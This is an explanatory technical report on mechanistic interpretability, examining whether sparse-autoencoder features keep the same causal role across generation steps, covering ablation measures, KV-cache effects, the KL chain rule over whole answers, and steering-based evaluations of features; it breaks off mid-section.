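# Testing whether features keep the same causal role as a language model generates text

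## Features, ablation and the next-token test

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of AI research that explains what a neural network does in terms of the computations inside it. In language models, much of this work studies features, which are directions in the model's internal activations that respond to a recognisable property of a text, such as a mention of cold things or a word about trust. Knowing when a feature responds is not enough to know what it does, so researchers switch it off (an ablation), run the model again and measure how the output changes. They usually do this with a next-token test, which measures the change in a single prediction, the next token (a word or a piece of one).

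Most answers are many tokens long, and the model computes each token in a separate forward pass. A feature that matters for the first token may therefore have a different effect, or none, on the tenth. A next-token test doesn't show whether this happens.

### Generating text one step at a time

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce an answer, software picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Each run is called a forward pass, and a forward pass that yields one new token is called a generation step. Step 1 takes in the prompt and yields the first token of the answer. Step 2 takes in that first token and yields the second.

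The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product with one factor per step. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) gives it in logarithms, where the product becomes a sum:

log P(y | x) = Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and yₜ is the t-th token of the answer. Every term after the first depends on tokens that the model itself produced, which are inputs just as the prompt tokens are. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) gives a French example. After the model has generated "Le chien est", a standard method for crediting a prediction to its inputs gives most of the credit for the next word, "noir", to those three words.

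In a forward pass, each token position has its own vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds something to it. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open Google model used in many of this field's experiments, the vector has 2,304 entries and passes through 26 layers. At the end, the model normalises the vector at the last position and multiplies it by a large matrix, which gives one score, or logit, per vocabulary item. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because layers only add to the residual stream, it is a sum of contributions, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) emphasises. It therefore makes sense to subtract one contribution and leave the rest.

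Information moves between positions through attention. At each position, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value from the residual stream. It compares the current position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and how well they match determines how much of each position's value it copies to the current position. Positions in these models never attend to later ones, so a new token cannot change the keys and values of earlier tokens. The software stores these keys and values in the key-value cache for later steps to reuse. Step 1 processes the entire prompt, and each later step processes only one new position.

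This gives a feature two ways to affect a later step, such as step 20. It can be active at the position that step 20 processes, or it can have been active at an earlier position and changed what the cache stores. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes how the cache changes. An active feature adds its direction to the residual stream, which shifts the key that the next attention layer computes at that position. The shifted key makes later positions attend to that position more or less. A feature can do this without being connected to any particular word.

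### Splitting an activation into features

Individual neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, probably because a model represents more features than it has dimensions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few features out of a large dictionary. An encoder computes an activation aᵢ for each feature i, most of which come out as zero on any given input. A decoder then multiplies each activation by that feature's own direction dᵢ and adds up the results. With h for the activation vector, the decomposition is

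h = b + Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ + ε

where b is a constant vector and ε is the error, the part of h that the SAE fails to reproduce. A transcoder is a close relative that predicts a layer's output from its input.

The encoder determines when a feature is active, and the decoder direction determines what it adds. Liu and Deng passed decoder directions through the model's output matrix to see which tokens they favour. One feature at layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B favours "trusted", "Trust", "distrust" and "mistrust", and another favours "freezer", "ice" and "refrigeration", but many features don't favour such clearly related words.

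Replacing h with its reconstruction changes the model's computation before any feature is ablated, and the error term can be large. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026), a study of how the choice of token affects ablation results, reports that a released SAE for Gemma-2-2B reconstructed most positions well (cosine similarity of about 0.93 with the original vector) but the first position badly (0.44).

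### Removing one feature

The remedy is to subtract the feature's contribution and leave everything else alone:

h′ = h − aᵢdᵢ

Encoding h, setting aᵢ to zero, decoding, and adding ε back gives the same result. The forward pass then continues from h′, and the experimenter compares its output with that of the untouched run. The experimenter can also leave ε out of both runs. If only the ablated run omits ε, the measured effect includes the SAE's own error.

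Some experimenters set the activation to its average over a dataset instead of zero. Heimersheim and Nanda think this is slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for an arbitrary activation. It does for an SAE feature, which is zero on most inputs. More broadly, they advise avoiding ablation in most situations and instead copying in activations from a second, similar prompt ("The Louvre is in" for "The Colosseum is in"). This tests only the difference between the prompts and keeps the model's activations closer to their normal range. The advice applies less strongly to a single SAE feature than to a whole layer, whose output mixes many kinds of information. But removing one feature while leaving on the features that usually occur with it may still produce a vector that never occurs in practice.

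That leaves the choice of what to measure. Four measures are common.

| Measure | How to compute it | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | Logit of the right token minus logit of a chosen wrong one, before and after ablation | Can move because the wrong token changed, or because the ablation damaged the model generally |
| Change in log-probability | log P′(right token) − log P(right token), with P′ from the ablated run | Barely moves while the right token stays close to certain |
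| KL divergence | Σᵥ P(v) log [P(v) / P′(v)], over every token v in the vocabulary | Counts shifts among tokens that have no bearing on the task |
| Accuracy | Share of prompts on which the right token still ranks first | Misses every change that leaves the top token in place |

Where the measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, because contributions to the residual stream add up in logits. Probabilities distort these contributions, since the same increase of 2 logits can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The choice of measure can also change which positions look important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports factual recall experiments on GPT-2 XL in which the last token of the subject's name had a larger share of the effect when measured by probability than by logit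 difference. The same problem affects comparisons between generation steps, because some tokens in an answer are nearly certain, such as the second half of a long word, while others have many plausible alternatives.

### One test from start to finish

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (July 2026), Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues ran a next-token test that is more careful than most. They wanted to separate features tied to stable information, such as which country a city is in, from features that support an operation on whatever the prompt supplies, such as copying. They call the first kind value-like and the second pointer-like, after the programming terms. They used SAEs with about 65,000 features each to decompose Gemma-2-2B's residual stream after layer 12. The SAEs had three designs, which enforce sparsity in different ways: ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka Batch TopK.

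For the pointer-like features the team built four tasks:

- Literal Sequence Copying repeats a string of random words, and the model has to supply the word that followed the string the first time.
- Word Content assigns labels to sets of trigger words. If "produce" and "smell" together mean "find", then a jumble of words that contains both calls for the answer "find".
- PrOntoQA asks the model to complete rules about made-up categories.
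- Token Translation gives a few translated words and asks for one more.

Each task had 50,000 examples spread over 1,000 prompt families, where a family is a fixed template or mapping with many queries. Every correct answer was a single token. The team kept only examples that the unablated model answered correctly, so accuracy before ablation was 100%.

They then looked at the last token of the prompt, the position from which the model predicts the answer. They selected features that were active there on at least 90% of all examples and, in at least 90% of the families, on at least 90% of the queries. This screens out features that respond to particular words. Between 4 and 78 features passed, depending on the task and SAE. They removed all the selected features at once, only at that position, kept the error term, and counted how often the model still ranked the correct token first. As a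 control, they removed 20 random sets of the same size, matched for how often and how strongly their features fire.

On Word Content with the TopK SAE, removing 9 features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. The matched random sets left it at 93.6% on average. The full results, with the number of removed features in brackets, vary a good deal:

| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka Batch TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
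| Literal Sequence Copying | 95.7% (5) | 65.1% (5) | 64.3% (4) |
| Word Content | 76.5% (25) | 18.4% (9) | 19.9% (14) |
| PrOntoQA | 71.3% (78) | 47.1% (22) | 17.9% (20) |
| Token Translation | 89.9% (27) | 72.9% (14) | 66.0% (16) |

In all twelve cells, removing random sets left average accuracy between 92.1% and 98.7%, and removing the selected set lowered accuracy more, by a wide margin in most cells. The selected features therefore contribute to the first answer token. Hoang and colleagues point out that removing the features together does not show that each one is necessary.

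The columns differ for the same model and task, so the result depends partly on the dictionary. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the same dependence in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, which tests features that fire on only one word. Deleting such a feature lowered the logit of its word in 178 of 208 combinations of layer, model and SAE. But with SAEs from one family, LlamaScope, the word nearly always returned to within twice its former rank, as if other features could compensate for the missing one.

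For anyone interested in longer answers, the second half of the study by Hoang and colleagues may matter more than the accuracy figures. They removed features one at a time in many contexts and recorded which way the logits moved. Of 239 pointer-like selections, 159 showed no pattern that their method could classify. Of the remaining 80, 74 moved the logits in many different directions, and only 3 moved them the same way each time. Hoang and colleagues find this consistent with the function of such features, because copying "apple" and copying "car" have to raise different logits. A feature can therefore support the same operation in every context while promoting a different word each time.

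### Why the tests stop at one token

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) states that almost all mechanistic interpretability research studies tasks whose output is a single token. *Query Circuits* (2025) says that its own method and existing methods for finding circuits (the subnetworks behind a behaviour) have the same restriction, because assigning credit to components across several forward passes is a complex problem that nobody has fully solved.

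Limiting the test to the next token saves compute. Testing k components on n prompts takes on the order of n × k forward passes, so 500 features and 1,000 prompts require 500,000 passes for the first token. Repeating the test at each of 50 steps raises the total to 25 million, although caching makes the later passes require much less compute than the first. Gradient-based approximations score all components at once with two forward passes and one backward pass, but they also need a number to approximate, and a single token provides an obvious one.

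Having a clear target is probably the bigger reason to use the next-token test. In Word Content the right answer is "find", so researchers can check whether the model ranks it first. Liu and Deng removed features that favour a recognisable group of words and measured the logit of each feature's top word, which is an equally clear target. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 logits, depending on the layer and model, against 0.02 to 0.13 for comparison features of equal strength. A forty-token answer has no such target, because many different answers would be acceptable.

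In a next-token test, the ablated and untouched runs receive the same input tokens, so any difference in their predictions comes from the ablation. When the model continues from its own output, however, an ablation that changes the first generated token also changes the input to every later step. By step 5 the two runs may be halfway through different sentences, and a difference in their predictions would then reflect both the feature's influence and the different text.

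### Three ways for a role to change

A question about later steps can keep this advantage if the text so far stays fixed. A feature's role at a step is the effect that ablating it at that step has on that step's prediction, given the same preceding tokens. With KL divergence as the measure, the size of feature i's role at step t is

Rₜ(i) = KL( P(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ P′(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

where P′ comes from a run that subtracts aᵢdᵢ at step t alone and leaves the cached keys and values of earlier steps as they were. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* defines a measure that sums terms of nearly this form over an answer, with the expected tokens as the preceding text and the intervention in force in every term. Step 1 needs one further decision, because its forward pass covers the whole prompt: an experimenter has to choose between ablating at the last prompt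 position, as Hoang and colleagues did, and ablating at all of them.

"The feature's role changes during generation" can then mean that its activation changes, that its effect changes, or that the set of features that matters changes. These claims need different evidence, and any of them can hold without the others. Invented figures for four features show how they come apart:

| Feature | Activation at step 1 | Activation at step 5 | Effect at step 1 (nats) | Effect at step 5 (nats) |
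|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.60 |

A change in activation is the easiest to establish because it requires no intervention, only running the model over the text and recording aᵢ at each step. When a feature's activation is zero, as A's is at step 5, ablating it subtracts nothing, so its role at that step is exactly zero. A may still influence step 5 through the cache, but that influence comes from an earlier step. A feature can also be active and have little effect. B is as active at step 5 as at step 1 but has almost no effect at step 5.

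Real features behave like B often enough to make activation a poor guide to their effects. Noël measured the effects of single features, each at up to six tokens where it was active, and attributed 67.4% of the variance to the token, more than to the feature's identity, the SAE and their interaction combined. The strength of the activation, its rank among the tokens measured and the relative position in the text jointly explained 0.5% of that variation. The tokens came from ordinary Wikipedia text, not from a model's output. We should therefore expect a feature's effect to differ between step 1 and step 5 anyway, and a difference alone does not show that generation has anything to do with it.

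An effect can also change in kind while staying the same size, and KL divergence measures only the size. Ablating a copying feature might produce a KL divergence of 0.3 nats at every step, even though the feature makes a different word more likely each time. Whether its role is constant depends on whether "role" means the copying operation or the words it makes more likely. A test should define this in advance. Recording the change in logits alongside the KL divergence at least lets readers apply either definition.

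The set of features that matter is a property of the whole dictionary and depends on the rule for membership. If the rule is an effect above 0.05 nats, the set in the table changes from A, B and C to C and D. If the rule is the two largest effects, it changes from A and B to C and D. Under this second rule, C joins only because the effects of A and B fell, while its own activation and effect stayed the same. It can therefore be true that "different features matter later" without this showing how any one feature changed.

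*Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) provides the closest evidence on real answers. It compares feature attributions, which estimate each feature's influence on a token, across positions in generated continuations. In a test on Qwen3-4B, steering along a combination of features drawn from the entire continuation gave the largest average response. Combinations drawn from only the first token or the first five tokens gave smaller responses in the same direction. This could happen because the set of influential features changes over the answer but keeps many of its members, or because the set stays fixed and measurements from a single token are noisy. Only ablating features at separate steps could distinguish these explanations.

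## How removing a feature affects later text

A feature's role at step t covers only the model's prediction at that step, but removing the feature can also affect later steps. An ablation at step 1 can change the fifth or fiftieth token of an answer, sometimes without changing the first.

### Three routes to the rest of the answer

Suppose an experimenter removes a feature at a middle layer, at the last position of the prompt, and lets the model run normally from step 2 onward. This is a one-step ablation. (A sustained ablation would go on removing the feature at every later step.) The removal can act on the answer by three routes:

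- On the direct route, the removal changes the probabilities of the first token.
- On the cache route, it changes the keys and values stored for that position, so later predictions can change even if the text so far is identical.
- On the token route, the new probabilities lead the software to pick a different first token, and every later step continues a different text.

These are the only three routes. Attention is the only path between positions, as *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) points out, so each step passes on only the cache and the chosen token. One route can lead to another, as when an altered cache leaves the first four tokens unchanged but changes the fifth, and with it the text that follows.

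A next-token test measures the direct route. If the experimenter ablates the feature at every prompt position, the test also measures the part of the change that attention carries from earlier positions to the last one within step 1. It does not measure effects from step 2 onward.

The layer at which a feature is removed limits how much of the effect can reach later steps through the cache. Removing a feature changes keys and values only in the layers above it, at the positions where the experimenter removed it and at later positions that read from those positions. Removing a feature after the last layer's attention therefore changes nothing in the cache. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general rule that edits at the end of the prompt persist only if they can affect a key or value that later steps will read. Hoang and colleagues removed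 features about halfway up Gemma-2-2B, so roughly half of the model's layers could have passed the change on to later steps.

Changing the cache alone can also affect later text. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) guides the rest of the answer by changing the stored keys and values once, after the model has processed the prompt.

### A different answer after the same first token

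Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, observed the cache route in a very short answer. They asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, to pick an integer between 1 and 30. It picked 17, which it writes one digit at a time. They then changed the activation of a single neuron in layer 29, at the last position before the number, from −9.86 to −8.04. This moved it a little under a fifth of the way to zero, so the edit resembles a weak ablation. They removed the edit before the model processed its first digit, but the second digit still changed, and the model answered 15.

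Both runs wrote "1" first, so the text at the second step was the same, and nothing was edited at that step. But the log-odds of "7" over "5" had still fallen from +0.390 to −0.030 nats. A next-token test at the first digit would have found almost no effect, because a leading "1" was practically certain with or without the edit. In both cases, 17 and 15 together held more than 99.98% of the probability among the thirty possible answers.

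To confirm that the cache carried the change, Huang and Liu exchanged stored keys and values between the two runs just before the model processed the "1". Exchanging them in all the layers above the edit reproduced the other run's prediction exactly, as it must if the implementation is correct, since nothing else differs between the runs. Exchanging them in only layers 32 and 33 accounted for about 68% of the difference. Exchanging only the values in those two layers gave about 54%, and only the keys about 14%, so in this case the edit mostly changed what later positions copied and had less effect on which positions they attended to.

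Huang and Liu chose this prompt after the fact because it was the only one of eighteen on which an edit had changed the most likely answer. Its two leading answers were only 0.39 nats apart, compared with a median gap of about 19.8 nats across the eighteen prompts, so its answer was easier to change. On a reworded version of the prompt, a slightly stronger edit lowered the same log-odds from 10.93 to 10.57, and the answer stayed 17. The edits therefore had a measurable effect through the cache on both prompts but changed the text on only one. We can conclude that such changes are possible, but we can't estimate how often they occur.

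### Adding up the effect over a whole answer

The KL divergence between whole answers has a decomposition that shows what the first token leaves out. Write P for the untouched model, P′ for the ablated one, y for a complete answer including the marker that ends it, and y₍<t₎ for the tokens before step t. The divergence is an average over the answers that the untouched model gives:

KL(P ‖ P′) = Σ_y P(y | x) log [P(y | x) / P′(y | x)]

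Each of the two probabilities is a product with one factor per step, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum with one term per step:

log [P(y | x) / P′(y | x)] = Σₜ log [P(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) / P′(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)]

Now average the term for step t. The tokens after step t do not appear in it, so they drop out. For a given text y₍<t₎, averaging over the next token yₜ gives the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions after that text. An average over the possible texts y₍<t₎ remains. Taking out the first step, where there is no earlier text to average over, gives the chain rule:

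KL(P ‖ P′) = KL(P(· | x) ‖ P′(· | x)) + Σₜ₌₂ E[ KL(P(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ P′(· | x, y₍<t₎)) ]

The expectation E is an average over texts that the unmodified model generates. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) give the same identity for answers of any finite length and credit it to earlier work by Malagutti and colleagues.

No term in the sum can be negative, so the first-token KL is a lower bound on the KL between whole answers. If an ablation changes the first token's distribution by 0.5 nats, the distributions over whole answers differ by at least 0.5 nats. If the first token's distribution doesn't change, the distributions over whole answers may still differ by any amount, so a null result on a next-token test doesn't rule out an effect on the full answer.

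P′ must refer to the same intervention in every term. If the feature is ablated only at step 1, the terms from step 2 onward measure the effect carried through the cache, because the ablation is over and both runs have the same preceding text. If the ablation is sustained, those terms also include the direct effect of removing the feature again at each later step. In both cases the terms differ from the role Rₜ defined earlier, which comes from ablating the feature only at step t, with a clean cache. Adding up R₁, R₂ and so on therefore combines results from separate experiments and does not give the KL divergence produced by any single ablation.

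The number task provides a real case of the decomposition. Huang and Liu split the KL divergence over the thirty possible answers into a part for the leading digit and a part for the choice among numbers that share a leading digit. Pooled over their eighteen prompts, the leading digit accounted for 40.9% of the divergence. A test that stopped at the first digit would have missed the other 59.1%. (They average over the edited model's answers, which is the opposite direction to the formula above.)

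### Two worked examples

In both examples the model writes two tokens, and the first is either A or B.

(a) The untouched model chooses A or B with equal probability, and the ablation does not affect this choice. After A, the second token is C with probability 0.9 and D with probability 0.1, and the ablation moves these to 0.5 and 0.5. After B, nothing changes. The first-token KL is zero. Along A, the KL at the second step is

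0.9 log(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.368 nats

The model writes A half the time, so the KL divergence between whole answers is 0.5 × 0.368 = 0.184 nats. All of this divergence comes from a step that a next-token test does not measure.

(b) The untouched model chooses A with probability 0.9, and the ablation lowers this to 0.1. The first-token KL is

0.9 log(0.9 / 0.1) + 0.1 log(0.1 / 0.9) = 1.758 nats

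After either token, the ablated and untouched models make identical predictions, so every later KL term is zero and the KL between whole answers is also 1.758 nats.

In (b), the next-token test measures the full divergence. Yet the texts differ from beginning to end, because the untouched model usually starts with A and the ablated model usually starts with B. Suppose that answers beginning with A average 400 tokens and answers beginning with B average 1,000. The ablation then raises the average length from 460 tokens to 940, but the divergence of 1.758 nats doesn't measure this change. The chain rule compares predictions after the same text, so it counts a change of token only at the step where it happens and leaves out the new token's effect on later text.

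The direction of the KL divergence also matters, because weighting texts by how often the untouched model writes them gives little weight to texts that only the ablated model tends to write. If the ablation in (b) also changed the second token after B from 0.9/0.1 to 0.5/0.5, this would add only 0.1 × 0.368 = 0.037 nats, since the untouched model writes B one time in ten. The ablated model writes B nine times in ten, so the same change would add 0.460 nats if P and P′ were exchanged. An experimenter who wants to know how the ablated model behaves in the texts it produces should report that direction as well.

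### Scoring several tokens at once

Alan Sun turned these two ways of comparing answers into measures for finding circuits, in an appendix to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*. One uses teacher forcing, which means feeding the model a fixed text, here the expected answer y*, whatever the model itself would have written:

Σₜ KL(P(· | x, y*₍<t₎) ‖ P′(· | x, y*₍<t₎))

The other measure is the KL divergence over the joint distribution of all the tokens, which the chain rule splits into a term for each token. Sun calls this measure "joint-token patching" and the teacher-forced one "next-token patching". The name "next-token patching" can be confusing because the teacher-forced measure covers every token of the answer, whereas a next-token test, both usually and in this report, covers only one.

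The two examples show how the scores differ, in nats:

| | First token only | Teacher-forced, expected answer begins with A | Teacher-forced, expected answer begins with B | Joint distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example (a) | 0 | 0.368 | 0 | 0.184 |
| Example (b) | 1.758 | 1.758 | 1.758 | 1.758 |

The teacher-forced score depends on the text the experimenter supplies. In (a) it is either twice the joint score or zero. This dependence is acceptable for a sum such as 48 + 75, which has one right answer, but it is a problem for an open question, where the experimenter has to pick one of many answers. In (b) all the scores agree, and none of them measures what happens on the token route.

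Sun used the teacher-forced measure in experiments on adding numbers of up to eight digits, and gave each connection in the model one score for the entire answer. This score is useful for finding the connections that matter to addition, but it can't show whether a connection matters for the first digit of the sum or the last, because it adds together the effects on all the digits. Testing whether a connection's role changes requires a separate score for each position in the answer.

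Teacher forcing also works with log-probabilities in place of KL divergence. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) traces how models that take images as input read values off bar charts. It adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer and compares the total for the correct value with the total for the value in an altered chart. The paper's stated reason is that a number can span several tokens, and the first token is a poor stand-in for the rest. For example, if the values 17 and 15 were split into digits, their first-token scores would be the same, since both start with 1.

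The joint measure is not hard to estimate from sampled texts, although Sun notes that the average over all possible texts is hard to compute when answers are long. Amini and colleagues sample texts from one of the two models, compute the exact KL divergence over the vocabulary at each step, add up the steps and average over the texts. The result is correct on average and never negative. A simpler method, which uses only the probabilities of the sampled tokens, is also correct on average, but it varies more and can give a negative estimate even though the true divergence can't be negative. Amini and colleagues compared the methods on GPT-2 models before and after training them to write favourable film reviews. Both methods gave a divergence of 6.76 nats. With one sampled text per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.11 for the stepwise method and 0.16 for the simpler one.

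Ablation researchers can estimate the joint measure by having the untouched model write a number of answers, feeding each one to both models, and recording the KL divergence at every step. The sum along one answer is Sun's teacher-forced measure, applied to the model's own answer instead of an expected one, and the average of these sums over answers estimates the joint measure. Because each step is recorded separately, researchers can also see where in the answer the divergence arises. The estimate is valid only if the texts come from the distribution in the formula. If the software samples at a lowered temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely, the KL terms must use that temperature too. A single greedy answer, made by always taking the most likely token, gives the divergence along that answer but no average over others.

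### What a different first token does to the rest

KL scores don't measure how changing a token affects the text that follows, so the size of that effect has to come from experiments. In *Beyond the Opening* (October 2026), Liu, Yan and colleagues measured the effect on reasoning length in three open reasoning models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1: Qwen-1.5B, Qwen-7B and Llama-8B. These models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. On GSM8K school mathematics problems, more than nine chains in ten began with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First", and those that began with "Okay" or "Alright" were much longer. The difference remained when the team forced every chain to begin with a given word, so the word itself contributes to the length.

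A different opening naturally leads to different sentences, and those sentences could explain the whole effect. To rule this out, Liu and colleagues took finished chains, replaced only the first token, kept the next 199 tokens exactly as they were, and let the model continue. They drew three continuations per edited chain and compared them with continuations of the unedited text. The table gives the mean number of reasoning tokens still to come on GSM8K:

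| Model | "Okay" or "Alright" kept | Replaced by "To" | Replaced by "First" | "To" or "First" kept | Replaced by "Okay" | Replaced by "Alright" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 1,461 | 419 | 525 | 48 | 510 | 496 |
| Qwen-7B | 1,019 | 483 | 347 | 43 | 75 | 62 |
| Llama-8B | 1,348 | 683 | 666 | 47 | 235 | 194 |

Accuracy fell by only 0.3 to 3.1 percentage points, so the shortened chains were not simply broken. The right-hand half of the table covers fewer problems (only 165 of 500 for Qwen-1.5B) because chains that begin with "To" or "First" often end before 200 tokens. The effect is smaller on some tasks, such as programming problems, where switching to a short opening cut the remaining length by only 5% to 13%.

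The first word can still affect later text when the next 199 tokens are the same. To study how, Liu and colleagues compared the models' next-token distributions under two openings, "First" and "Okay", at each position of the same text. The distributions differed little at most positions. The 10% of positions with the largest differences accounted for roughly 69% to 82% of the total difference, and some of these came late in the chain. The models also tended to attend more strongly to the first token at these positions. When the team blocked attention to the first token wherever the difference exceeded a threshold, the gap in length between texts generated from the two openings shrank by 51% to 96% on the two mathematics collections. Blocking it at every third position reduced the gap less, although this affected more of the text. The result was less clear on programming problems, where blocking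 at every third position worked better for two of the three models.

A replaced token therefore affects later steps in two ways. It leads to different text, and later positions read its keys and values from the cache. To close the token route, every generated token, including the first, must be the same in both runs. If the first token differs, its keys and values still affect later steps even when the rest of the text is held fixed. When all the tokens match, a one-step ablation can reach later steps only through the cache, so the two routes can be measured separately.

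In the study, Qwen-7B's chains on logic problems averaged 926 tokens after "Okay" and 283 after "First". If an ablation lowered the probability of "Okay" from 60% to 40%, raised that of "First" from 40% to 60%, and had no other effect, the average chain would be about 129 tokens shorter. The first-token KL would be 0.08 nats, which a researcher might well dismiss as small. The study replaced tokens rather than ablating features, so it does not show that any ablation has effects this large. All three models also learned from the same source model, and other model families may depend less on their opening words.

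### When the first token is enough

When an answer is one token long, the chain rule has only one term, apart from the one for the end-of-answer marker, so a next-token test covers the whole answer. The four tasks that Hoang and colleagues used have one-token answers.

A next-token test is also enough when the answer is longer but its first token determines the property of interest. For example, a model may answer a multiple-choice question with a letter and then an explanation. If the researcher cares only about the letter, they need to measure only the effect on the first token. Removing the feature may still change the explanation through the cache, but the test would not detect that change.

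The first token may not determine the answer, so it is worth checking sampled replies. A reply that starts with "No" can end by conceding the point, and a leading "1" does not distinguish 15 from 17. First-token tests suit reasoning models especially poorly, because the verdict may come a thousand tokens after "Okay". A common remedy is to supply the opening words, such as "The number is", and test the next token. This tests the decisive token, but the result may not hold for a different opening. Such set-ups can also be sensitive to other changes. Huang and Liu report that, with "The number is" fixed, their model gave 17 an average probability of 0.284 over six questions. Adding an empty block where reasoning would normally go raised this to 0.854.

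The first-token KL is mathematically guaranteed to equal the KL for the whole answer in only one remaining case, when the feature is ablated for one step after the last layer's attention, which leaves the cache unchanged. Even then, as example (b) shows, the KL measures how far apart the two sets of answers are but doesn't show how the answers differ.

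## How well next-token effects predict effects on whole outputs

An ablation can change an answer without changing its first token, as the number task showed. A next-token test would still be a good way to choose features if those with large effects on one prediction usually had large effects on whole answers. The best evidence on this comes from steering, which amplifies a feature instead of removing it. The experimenter adds a multiple of the feature's decoder direction dᵢ to the residual stream at every generation step. If next-token effects carry information about generation, they should predict which features steer well.

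### Scoring a feature by one prediction

Researchers usually choose features for steering by looking at the texts that activate them. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that this often picks the wrong features, because what activates a feature can differ from what the feature does to the output. They measure the two separately, both times using the 20 tokens that score highest when the feature's decoder direction is multiplied by the model's output matrix.

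The input score is the share of sentences in which the feature was most active on one of these 20 tokens. The researchers computed it from up to 100 sentences in which the feature was strongly active.

The output score comes from an intervention. The model reads a neutral opening, "In my experience,", while the researchers raise the feature's activation by ten times that of the strongest feature present. In the resulting next-token distribution, they find the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens. If its probability is p\* and its rank is r\*, in a vocabulary of |V| tokens, they compute

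m = (1 − r\*/|V|) · p\*

and the output score is m with the amplification minus m without it. The second term is close to zero for a neutral opening, so one forward pass per feature is enough. The rank hardly matters either. Gemma-2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so even a rank of 1,000 multiplies p\* by 0.996. In practice, the output score is roughly the probability of the feature's most likely word once the feature is amplified.

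In Gemma-2, a layer-22 feature that favours "hair" has an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0, and amplifying it moderately makes the model write coherently about hair. A layer-8 feature that favours "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. It has no clear effect until it is amplified very strongly, when the model repeats "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The output score doesn't measure this effect because it counts only the feature's own 20 tokens, but a KL divergence would.

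Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of the layers, input scores were high and output scores were near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. A low output score is therefore normal for a middle-layer feature and doesn't mean that the feature has no effect.

### Checking the score on generated text

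Arad and colleagues tested whether a feature's output score predicts steering by having the models continue 50 neutral openings by up to 20 tokens each while amplifying one feature. They counted how often the feature's 20 tokens appeared, and for each feature chose the amplification strength that best balanced this count against the fluency of the text. Without filtering, the average was about 0.5 to 0.6 appearances per text. Keeping only features with output scores above 0.9 raised it to between 1.1 and 1.4, while random subsets of the same size brought no significant improvement. Among features from the later layers alone, filtering raised the average from about 0.8 to the same 1.1 to 1.4, so choosing late layers doesn't fully explain the gain.

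This test is somewhat circular, since the score and the count use the same 20 tokens. It still shows that a word that a feature makes likely after "In my experience," also tends to appear when the model continues other openings. But a low score doesn't rule out an effect. A threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the features and raised the average count by around 0.4, which implies that the discarded features still averaged 0.2 to 0.3 appearances per text. Some of those appearances may be common words that the model would have written anyway.

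The second test avoids the circularity. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering methods, has a language model rate each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the intended concept, whether it is fluent and whether it addresses the instruction. The harmonic mean of the three ratings is the steering score, so an answer that fails on any of them scores zero. Arad and colleagues ran it on 1,000 features of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, with answers of up to 128 tokens:

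| Features included | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All, as AxBench published | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The paper's main claim is that filtering features improved scores two- to threefold over AxBench's published results. Compared with the paper's own rerun, the strictest filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. Most of the apparent gain at layer 31 came from the rerun itself, which used different instructions and possibly a less stable judge. By comparison, asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

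### Ninety dictionaries and a simpler rule

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (2026, first released in 2025), Wang, Hu and colleagues tested the usual alternative to measuring causal effects, which is to trust features with clear descriptions. They trained 90 SAEs on the middle layers of three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe each feature from 15 marked snippets of text and then predict which of 14 further snippets would activate it. To measure steering, they ran the AxBench procedure on 100 features per SAE.

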